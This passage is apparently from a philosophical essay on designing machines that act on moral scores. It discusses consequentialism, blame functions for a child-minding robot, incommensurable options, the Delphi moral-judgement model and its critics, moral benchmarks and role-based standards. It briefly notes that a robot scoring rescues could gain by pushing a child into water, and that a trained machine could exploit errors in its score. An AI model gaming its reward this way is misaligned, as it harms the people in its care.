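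Hare also imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge and no human weaknesses, who would not need everyday principles. This is a problem for designers, because the better a machine predicts results, the weaker Hare's case for giving it rules. On his view, a machine that never made mistakes should kill the young man if that really was for the best. The machine discussed here measures well-being perfectly but can still mispredict the effects of its actions, so it has a reason to follow rules.

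Nilekani, in *Second Order Consequentialism*, takes the indirect approach further and argues that we should adopt whichever moral theory would have the best consequences if we adopted it. A designer who agreed might have utilitarian reasons to build a machine that respects rights and never calculates a total.

### Integrity and special obligations

Bernard Williams objected in 1973 that utilitarianism makes it hard to understand the value of integrity. In one of his examples, George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, can take a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He is deeply opposed to such weapons, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. In the other example, a traveller called Jim meets a captain who is about to have twenty people shot. The captain will let nineteen of them go if Jim shoots one.

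A utilitarian would tell both men to accept. Williams thought this was probably the right answer for Jim, so his objection is mainly to how utilitarians reach it. They treat George's deepest commitments as one more preference that other people's interests can outweigh, and they hold him as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself.

Utilitarians reply that they count George's distress in full. They add that the people the weapons might kill have commitments too, and that giving extra weight to George's commitments just because he is the one choosing would be unfair to those people. A phone presumably has no commitments of this kind, so the objection matters most for the people whom a machine advises or directs. A careers program that maximised the total would recommend that George take the job unless his misery would be large enough to make the total higher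 if he refused.

People also have special obligations to their children, their friends and anyone to whom they have made a promise. A phone with access to its owner's bank account could often raise the total by sending her rent money to someone much poorer, but she would reasonably expect it to act for her. Utilitarians usually defend these obligations by pointing to their results. Frank Jackson, for example, claimed in 1991 that people do good efficiently when they look after their own friends and family. A post on the blog Crooked Timber (2003) avoids that claim by considering which world someone would choose without knowing her place in it. Its author would prefer a world where parents love their children and give them special attention to one where everyone maximises the total.

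This defence works quite well for the phone, because few people would buy one that gave their money away, but it is less convincing for families. Williams thought that a man who can save either his wife or a stranger should simply save his wife, and that if he also has to check whether morality permits it, he has had one thought too many.

### Rewriting moral theories as maximisation

Rights and special obligations are reasons not to maximise total well-being, but perhaps a machine could respect them by maximising something else. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that any plausible moral theory can be rewritten in this way. The method is to rank outcomes by whatever is relevant, under the theory, to whether an act is right. If breaking a promise is wrong, for example, outcomes that include a broken promise rank lower.

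Counting broken promises isn't enough. Most people think Abe should keep his promise even if breaking it would stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Abe therefore needs his own ranking, in which one promise broken by him is worse than two broken by other people.

Brown showed that some theories can't be rewritten as maximising a single ranking that is the same for everyone. With a limited number of options, a theory can be rewritten in this way exactly when it meets three conditions:

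1. **Agent neutrality:** given the same possible outcomes, the same choices are right whoever is choosing.
2. **No moral dilemmas:** at least one of the available choices is always right.
3. **Dominance:** if x is right and y is wrong in one situation, y is never right in any situation where x is available.

Side constraints violate agent neutrality, because they require each person to avoid violating rights herself. A theory that absolutely forbids violating any right allows moral dilemmas if someone can be in a position where every option violates a right. Dominance rules out a theory that counts an act as right if it achieves at least 80% of the best available total.

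| Totals available | Totals that count as right |
|---|---|
| 120, 100, 80 | 120 and 100 |
| 100, 80, 60 | 100 and 80 |

The option with a total of 100 is available and right in both rows, but the option with 80 is wrong in the first row and right in the second. No fixed ranking can give both results if the right options are always the top-ranked ones.

Brown thinks these limits are good news for consequentialists, because a theory that could agree with every moral view would have no content. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) goes further and argues that even standard Kantian and Aristotelian theories resist the method.

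The lack of a common ranking matters less to a designer, who needs a function for only one machine. But that function would have to depend on who acts and when. Otherwise a machine in the position of Thomson's poisoner would kill the young man to reduce the number of people it had killed.

Risk makes absolute prohibitions even harder to express as a score. If killing has a finite penalty, a large enough benefit can outweigh it. If the penalty is infinite, every action with any chance of killing someone has an expected utility of minus infinity, so driving carefully gets the same score as driving drunk.

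Even a successful rewriting doesn't tell the designer which acts are right. For Brown, "the good" in such a theory means whatever we ought to maximise, so the designer must already know what is right to construct the ranking. The philosopher W. D. Ross, for example, thought that broken promises are bad only because it is wrong to break them. The method still has practical uses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seth Lazar rewrites a theory of duties as a ranking so that he can use decision theory to apply it under uncertainty.

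### Blame and responsibility

In *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction*, Yun, Oren and Croitoru (2022) tried to include responsibility in a score for a robot that looks after children. In their example, a child in a lake scores −0.2 and a rescued child scores 0.5. A robot that adds up the scores earns 0.3 by pushing a child into the lake and pulling her out, but 0 by leaving her alone.

Much of this problem comes from scoring a rescued child higher than one who never fell in. If both scored 0, pushing a child in would lower the robot's total by 0.2, and the robot would still have a reason to rescue a child who fell in by accident. But the total would be the same whether the child slipped or the robot pushed her, so it would not reflect who was to blame.

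Yun and colleagues propose scoring the whole sequence of events. One function averages the scores. Another, for blame, ignores positive scores and the starting state, then divides the remaining negative scores by the number of bad states. A third does the same but counts a bad state less each time it recurs. The table shows their results for sequences that begin with the child already in the water.

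| What happens next | Average | Blame | Blame, with repeats discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot rescues her | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| The robot rescues her, she goes back in, and it rescues her again | 0.15 | −0.10 | −0.05 |

With the average, the robot has no reason to avoid pushing the child back in after a rescue. Both blame functions penalise this, but they take only the states as input, so a child who slips lowers the score as much as one whom the robot pushes. Under the third function, the score is −0.050 after the child has gone back in once, −0.056 after twice and −0.054 after three times. Each push from the third on slightly improves the robot's score.

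Yun and colleagues list nine properties that such a function might need, and none of their three functions has them all. No function could, because one property requires any sequence with a single state to score 0 and another requires it to score the utility of that state. They conclude that responsibility and blame are hard to capture with standard utilities, partly because both depend on causes, obligations and intentions. A more complicated function could include these factors, but somebody would first have to decide how they determine blame, and the score would only reflect that decision.

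### Options that no single number can rank

If a single number measures how good each option is, then any two options are equally good or one is better. Suppose the phone's owner can take a teaching job near her friends or a research job abroad, and thinks neither is better. If the jobs were equally good, an extra $100 a year would make the teaching job better. But she would probably still be torn, so it seems the jobs were not equally good either.

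Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), called two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. He thought reason does not settle the choice between them, so a person can reasonably choose either. He also thought refusing to compare some goods can be part of valuing them, so someone willing to put a price on a friendship may not fully understand what a friend is.

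Ruth Chang argued in 2002 that such options can still be comparable. Mozart was clearly more creative than a terrible painter, so those two can be compared. A series of painters, each slightly better than the last, could connect the terrible painter to Michelangelo. If one small improvement can't make a comparable pair incomparable, Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too, even if neither was more creative and they were not equally creative. Chang describes them as "on a par".

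Other philosophers think no new relation is needed. The owner may simply not know which job is better, and then a single number could still be correct. John Broome suggests that "better" is vague, so in some cases it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that one option is better.

A fitted score hides these possibilities. Suppose half of the raters choose teaching over research, and half still do when teaching pays $100 more, but 99% choose the better-paid teaching job over the original one. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison would predict that 68% choose the better-paid teaching job over research, and only 81% choose it over the original teaching job. Both predictions are wrong because the model has to place all three jobs on a single scale.

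A designer can instead use an incomplete ranking, which leaves some pairs of options unranked. Brown argues that an option is then among the best if no other option is better. Someone who promised to show you one of the most impressive sights in Britain can take you to Salisbury Cathedral if no other sight is more impressive, even if the cathedral can't be ranked against Stonehenge.

But a machine that accepts any option that isn't worse than the current one can still leave its owner worse off. It could exchange the better-paid teaching job for the research job, then exchange that for the ordinary teaching job, which pays $100 a year less than the first. To avoid this, the machine can remember the options it has given up and refuse anything worse than one of them, or it can ask her before each swap.

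## Whether collected judgements have moral authority

A designer can add rights, priority for the worse off or incomplete rankings to change how a machine uses people's judgements, but the judgements may still be wrong. A model trained in 1800 on the judgements of free citizens in a slaveholding society would probably have scored returning a runaway slave above hiding him. It might have predicted new judgements from the same citizens with 95% accuracy, and training it on more of their judgements would only have made it better at reproducing their mistake.

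Accuracy of this kind supports the claim that people judge X better than Y. Concluding that X is better requires a further premise, because of what philosophers call the gap between is and ought. The premise that whatever most people judge better is better would be sufficient, but it implies that slavery was right wherever most people approved of it. A weaker premise, that people's judgements are evidence about what is better, is much more plausible, since nobody can think about ethics without starting from somebody's judgements. However, it leaves open how good that evidence is.

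### The Delphi experiment

The best-known dispute about this gap concerns Delphi, a program from the Allen Institute for AI that gave a moral verdict on almost any situation a visitor typed in. It went online on 14 October 2021, according to The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021).

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, a language model with 11 billion parameters fine-tuned to predict people's moral judgements. The researchers trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements that they compiled from earlier datasets, including part of ETHICS. Many of the situations came from an advice column and from Reddit forums such as "Am I the Asshole?", but paid crowd workers supplied the judgements. Delphi returned "It's wrong" for killing a bear, "It's okay" for killing a bear to save a child,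 and "It's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child.

The researchers reported an overall accuracy of 92.8% for Delphi. This matches the average of two figures, 91.2% and 94.3%, from crowd workers who judged whether samples of Delphi's answers were plausible. Results from automatic comparison with the original labels varied widely by task.

| Task | Delphi | Always choosing the most common label |
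|---|---|---|
| Label an action good, bad or a matter of discretion | 80.4% | 40.6% |
| Label an action bad or not bad | 93.5% | 66.1% |
| Accept or reject a stated moral judgement | 98.0% | 50.0% |

The last task is easier than it looks because the researchers made the statements that Delphi should reject by reversing the judgement in acceptable ones. This produced odd statements such as "it is rude to protect the feelings of others".

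Visitors soon found verdicts that hardly anyone would defend. Futurism's *Scientists Built an AI to Give Ethical Advice* (2021) reports that Delphi returned "It's okay" for a white man walking towards you at night but gave a racist answer about a black man. Its verdict on playing loud music at 3am while a roommate slept changed to acceptable if the user added that it made her happy. A feature for comparing two situations ranked being a white man as "more morally acceptable" than being a Black woman, according to Dazed's *An ethical AI trained on human morals has turned racist*. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as acceptable, and gave a negative verdict only at $15 billion.

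Jiang and colleagues published more examples themselves. Practising the drums was okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30, and genocide was okay "if it creates jobs". Within days of the launch, the institute added a disclaimer to the site, and soon afterwards it required visitors to tick three boxes before asking anything.

### The criticism and the reply

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), Talat, Blix and colleagues criticised both Delphi and the idea of predicting moral judgements. Their paper developed from *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), which appeared a month after Delphi's launch.

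Some of their objections concern the data. The Norm Bank mixes moral judgements with other kinds, so Delphi returned "It's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but not immoral. Short texts also leave out context and can be ambiguous. In "Stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", the cheeseburger could be the weapon or something the victim has. Where the original datasets reported who the raters were, most were white Americans.

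Talat and colleagues' other objections would remain even if the data were perfect. A moral judgement tells people how things ought to be, so in their view a program that produces such judgements creates and reinforces norms, even if its makers only want to describe opinion. Averaging works for guessing the weight of an ox because a scale can check the answer, but no instrument can check a moral judgement. In some parts of Europe most people hold anti-Roma views, which a model trained on local judgements could learn. Moral views improve through debate, and people can't debate with a program or hold it responsible for a verdict assembled from thousands of strangers' answers. Talat and colleagues therefore call such models "unsafe at any accuracy". They would prefer safety features that work like seat belts, which protect people without any model of ethics.

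In a 2022 revision of their paper, Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi describes moral opinion much as the World Values Survey does. Researchers have used that survey since 1981 to report people's moral views without endorsing them. Jiang and colleagues said treating the most common opinion as binding would need further arguments, which they did not offer. Talat and colleagues had also objected that a moral system built from conflicting judgements would contradict itself. Jiang and colleagues answered that moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles.

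They took no position on whether moral claims can be objectively true. But they suggested that someone who believes in moral truth could see averaging judgements as a way to approach it, much as the average of many guesses approaches the number of marbles in a jar.

This comparison holds only if people's errors tend to cancel. If 101 people each have an independent 60% chance of judging a moral question correctly, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If a common prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time, and asking more people will make the wrong answer look more certain. Even someone who believes in objective moral truth has no reason to think that averaging people's judgements in 1800 would have revealed it.

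### The 2025 version

In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgements of US participants, and say most of the raters were educated and white. They say Delphi "certainly is not ready" to be an authoritative guide to everyday ethical decisions.

GPT-4 scored 79.5% on their test. They take this as a sign that general training doesn't fully teach a language model to predict moral judgements. The comparison favours Delphi, because Delphi had trained on more than a million examples labelled in the same way and GPT-4 was given none in its prompt. With thirty examples in the prompt, the older GPT-3 improved from 60.2% to 82.8%.

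To measure bias, the researchers combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them overall and 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the statements said that people "should have" each right, it rejected only 0.2%. Delphi may therefore have rejected some of the original statements because people in North Korea, for example, don't have all the rights they should. Further training on 78,131 queries from visitors to the site, with corrected answers, reduced the overall rejection rate from 1.3% to 0.7%.

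### Which criticisms apply to every learned score

This improvement suggests that better data and models can reduce many of the faults users found. Ambiguous sentences, missing context, health advice among the moral labels and a narrow group of raters are also faults of this particular system.

The gap between is and ought affects every learned score that a machine acts on. Delphi's site printed "It's wrong" without mentioning the raters. The comparison with surveys would be a good defence if the site had reported "80% of our US raters would call this wrong". A phone that sets an alarm based on a score goes further, because it uses the score as a reason to act, even if its makers say they are only describing opinion.

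The objection about responsibility also applies widely, but it is easier to answer. A hospital that follows a written protocol acts on value judgements from many people, and patients can still hold the hospital responsible. The company behind a learned score could accept responsibility in the same way, publish what went into the score and let people appeal.

"Unsafe at any accuracy" seems too strong for uses where a mistake does little harm. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to help detect hate speech and to choose more considerate sentences for short stories. The seat belt is also a poor model for a chatbot, because people ask chatbots for moral advice, and declining to answer is a choice that can be better or worse.

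### Tests without a ground truth

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that nobody can build a benchmark, or standard test, of how ethical a machine is. A benchmark compares a model's answers with correct ones, called the ground truth. On Moral Machine, the website about unavoidable car accidents, the only answers available are visitors' opinions, so a model can only be tested for agreement with those visitors. LaCroix and Luccioni consider dilemmas especially poor test questions because they are designed to have no right answer. Philosophers use them to bring out conflicts between theories.

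A moral benchmark also presupposes that there are moral facts and that researchers can know them. Philosophers dispute this in metaethics, the study of what morality is. Emotivists, for example, think "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false, while error theorists think all such claims are false. LaCroix and Luccioni add that even if there are moral facts, a deployed machine will meet rare situations that no test contains. They recommend talking about a machine's "values" instead of its "ethics", because this makes people ask whose values they are.

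Their argument works well against anyone who presents a test score as a measure of how ethical a model is. It doesn't show that moral tests are useless. Tests of driving and medical diagnosis leave out rare situations too, which is a reason not to treat a pass as a guarantee. And some people who deny objective moral facts think that morality depends on social conventions. For them, a survey of a society's conventions would be a fairly good answer key for that society. (It would also have approved of slavery in 1800, which is a reason to doubt their view.)

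Another reply is that wide agreement on clear cases is enough for modest uses. Emotivists and believers in moral facts both object to torturing a cat for fun, so both have reason to reject a model that approves of it. Failing a test of clear cases would then be strong evidence against a model, though passing would be only slight evidence in its favour. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) similarly accepts that moral dilemmas have no ground truth and suggests measuring a model against specific definitions of values in a particular context. But agreement on clear cases gives little guidance on the questions where people disagree, which is where they need it most. Wide agreement can also be mistaken, since many citizens in 1800 would have thought slavery clearly acceptable.

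Researchers have continued to build moral tests, and *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) lists many of them. Some now assess a model's reasoning as well as its verdicts. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) objects that these tests still use human answers as their ground truth, and proposes looking at structural conditions before deciding which values a model should have. This approach needs no answer key, but a model with consistently cruel values could presumably meet such conditions, so they can only be a first step.

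### Whose agreement counts

Wide agreement can also mean agreement within one country. To check this, Hendrycks and colleagues had people in India relabel examples from the commonsense morality part of ETHICS, and the new labels matched the originals 93.9% of the time. This is good evidence that the clear cases aren't peculiar to English-speaking countries in the West. It is weaker evidence about morality in general, because the researchers had already left out contested examples and only some Indians can judge scenarios written in English. It is also little evidence about the pleasantness score, because the Indian raters judged right and wrong, and what people find pleasant may vary more with food, climate and family life.

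Customs vary between societies more than judgements about clear cases do. Delphi returned "it's normal" for eating with the left hand in India, where many people consider it unclean. Even if countries agreed, they could all be mistaken. A survey of free citizens in ten slaveholding societies might have found almost unanimous agreement that slavery was acceptable.

### Better judges

The judgements might have more authority if they came from better judges. The philosopher Roderick Firth suggested in 1952 that right acts are those an ideal observer would approve of. Such an observer is impartial, knows all the non-moral facts and can vividly imagine everyone's experience. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, proposed that a machine should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. He called this coherent extrapolated volition.

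An ideal observer would know what slavery was like for the people enslaved, which many citizens in 1800 did not know or preferred not to imagine. But no ideal observer is available to give ratings, so nobody could check a model's predictions of what one would say. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) remarks that it is far from clear how to put such principles into practice. Two fully informed observers might also disagree. And the description of the ideal already contains moral views, since a slaveholder could have defined impartiality as fairness among citizens.

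A more practical idea is to predict what a particular person would want if she were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this only a partial solution, because someone who takes up a new way of life may come to value different things, and then neither set of preferences is better informed than the other.

Researchers can also collect judgements from experts. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compares language models with the general public and professional philosophers, using scenarios that mix morally relevant details with irrelevant ones. Philosophers may well be better at noticing which details matter. But that is a different skill from reaching the right conclusion, and philosophers can still reach the wrong one, as Aristotle did when he defended slavery.

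### Reflective equilibrium

Jiang and colleagues trace Delphi's approach to John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that philosophers could look for the principles behind many people's moral judgements. Rawls wanted only the considered judgements of competent judges, a stricter standard than crowd workers have to meet. By 1971 he thought moral theory has to "work from both ends". In this method, called reflective equilibrium, a person adjusts both her principles and her judgements until they agree.

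Suppose a man in 1800 believes that it is wrong to treat people differently without a good reason, that race is not a good reason, and that it is acceptable to enslave people because of their race. These beliefs conflict, so he has to give one up. If he is surest of the first two, he will reject slavery, whatever his neighbours think. Reflective equilibrium can therefore overturn a judgement that nearly everyone shares, which averaging people's judgements can't do. But the method also allows him to become consistent by deciding that race is a good reason after all, as many defenders of slavery did.

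In 2025, Jiang and colleagues built a hybrid system that partly follows Rawls's method. Given the query "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good", it collects Delphi's verdicts on the whole phrase, on rewordings and on parts such as "mass genocide". It adds verdicts from hand-written versions of ten moral principles, such as "do not kill", then identifies conflicts and searches for the answer that best fits the other verdicts. Its answer to this query was negative. The hybrid was 3.7 points more accurate than Delphi on morally charged trick questions and 2.0 points less accurate on the Norm Bank. It completes only half of Rawls's method, because the researchers chose the principles in advance and no judgement can lead the system to revise them.

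### Weighing moral theories by credence

A designer who can't decide between moral theories can give each one a credence, which is how likely she thinks it is to be right. In the simplest method, called maximising expected choiceworthiness, she multiplies each theory's score for an action by her credence in that theory and adds up the results.

Suppose a machine ordering lunch for an office can choose chicken or beans. Its designer has 80% credence in a theory on which only human enjoyment matters and chicken scores 1. She has 20% credence in a theory on which killing animals for food violates their rights and chicken scores −10. Beans score 0 under both theories. The expected score for chicken is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2, so the machine orders beans, even though the designer thinks the first theory is four times as likely to be right.

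This gives some protection against shared mistakes, because an unpopular view can prevail if wrongly ignoring it would be very bad. A citizen in 1800 with only a slight doubt about slavery would have had a strong reason not to own slaves.

The main problem is that nothing justifies the −10. One theory measures enjoyment and the other measures violations of rights, and neither specifies how much enjoyment one violation is worth. If the designer used −3 instead, the machine would order chicken.

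| How the designer compares the theories | Chicken | Beans | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating the right scores −10 | −1.2 | 0 | Beans |
| Violating the right scores −3 | 0.2 | 0 | Chicken |
| Each theory's worst option scores 0 and its best 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Chicken |

The last row gives both theories the same range, which removes any difference in stakes between them, as it did between people. With only two options, the machine then always follows the more likely theory. Theories are easier to compare when they share a unit, as when two utilitarian theories differ only on whether chickens' feelings count.

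As with an infinite penalty for killing, a theory that treats a violation as infinitely bad would determine the decision even at a credence of 1%. The designer also needs a source for her credences, and if she uses a public survey, she is relying on collected judgements again.

### Keeping several scores apart

A model can report moral considerations separately instead of combining them. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Delphi, took this approach in *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023). Their model lists values, rights and duties that bear on a situation, then estimates how relevant each one is and whether it supports or opposes the action. For a lie that spares a friend's feelings, it might list honesty against the lie and kindness in favour. A person who sees both can decide for herself, and a critic can point out a missing consideration.

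A machine that has to act still needs some way to choose between conflicting values, and the phone can't use a list of values alone to decide between punctuality and a promise. Developers can train a separate score for each value and weight the scores differently in different contexts, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this only combines solutions to several narrow problems. The list also depends on who supplies it. GPT-4 generated the training examples for *Value Kaleidoscope*, and a list written in 1800 might have included the owner's property rights but not the enslaved person's freedom.

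### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with standards that suit a system's social role, such as the role of an assistant. They point out that developers already do something like this. When raters compare a chatbot's answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, they are judging how well each answer meets a standard, which may differ from their own tastes. The wording of the question also matters. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, but whether it should write them also depends on the law and on other people's interests.

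On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what its user wants, or pretend to know which of two hard-to-compare options is better. It lets her values change without manipulating them, and may refuse to help her harm others. The phone would therefore tell its owner the evening before that the traffic looks bad and that she has promised her partner a quiet morning, then let her choose. Everyone with a stake in a system would negotiate its standards, which could differ from those of other systems, so nobody would need one ranking of outcomes for all of humanity.

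This fits a phone's special obligations to its owner much better than maximising a total does. But the standards are vague and can conflict, for instance when respecting the partner's wishes means helping the owner less. To train a machine to follow them, developers would still collect people's judgements of what counts as good assistance, so the machine could learn the raters' mistakes or exploit errors in the score. Negotiation is also difficult when a large company can do without an agreement and the people its product affects can't.

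A role can also be unjust in itself. Plantation overseers had a recognised role, with standards that slaveholders agreed on. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that the enslaved people were stakeholders too and would never have agreed to those standards. This reply is convincing, but it assumes that everyone affected must have a say, a moral premise that most free citizens in 1800 would probably have rejected.
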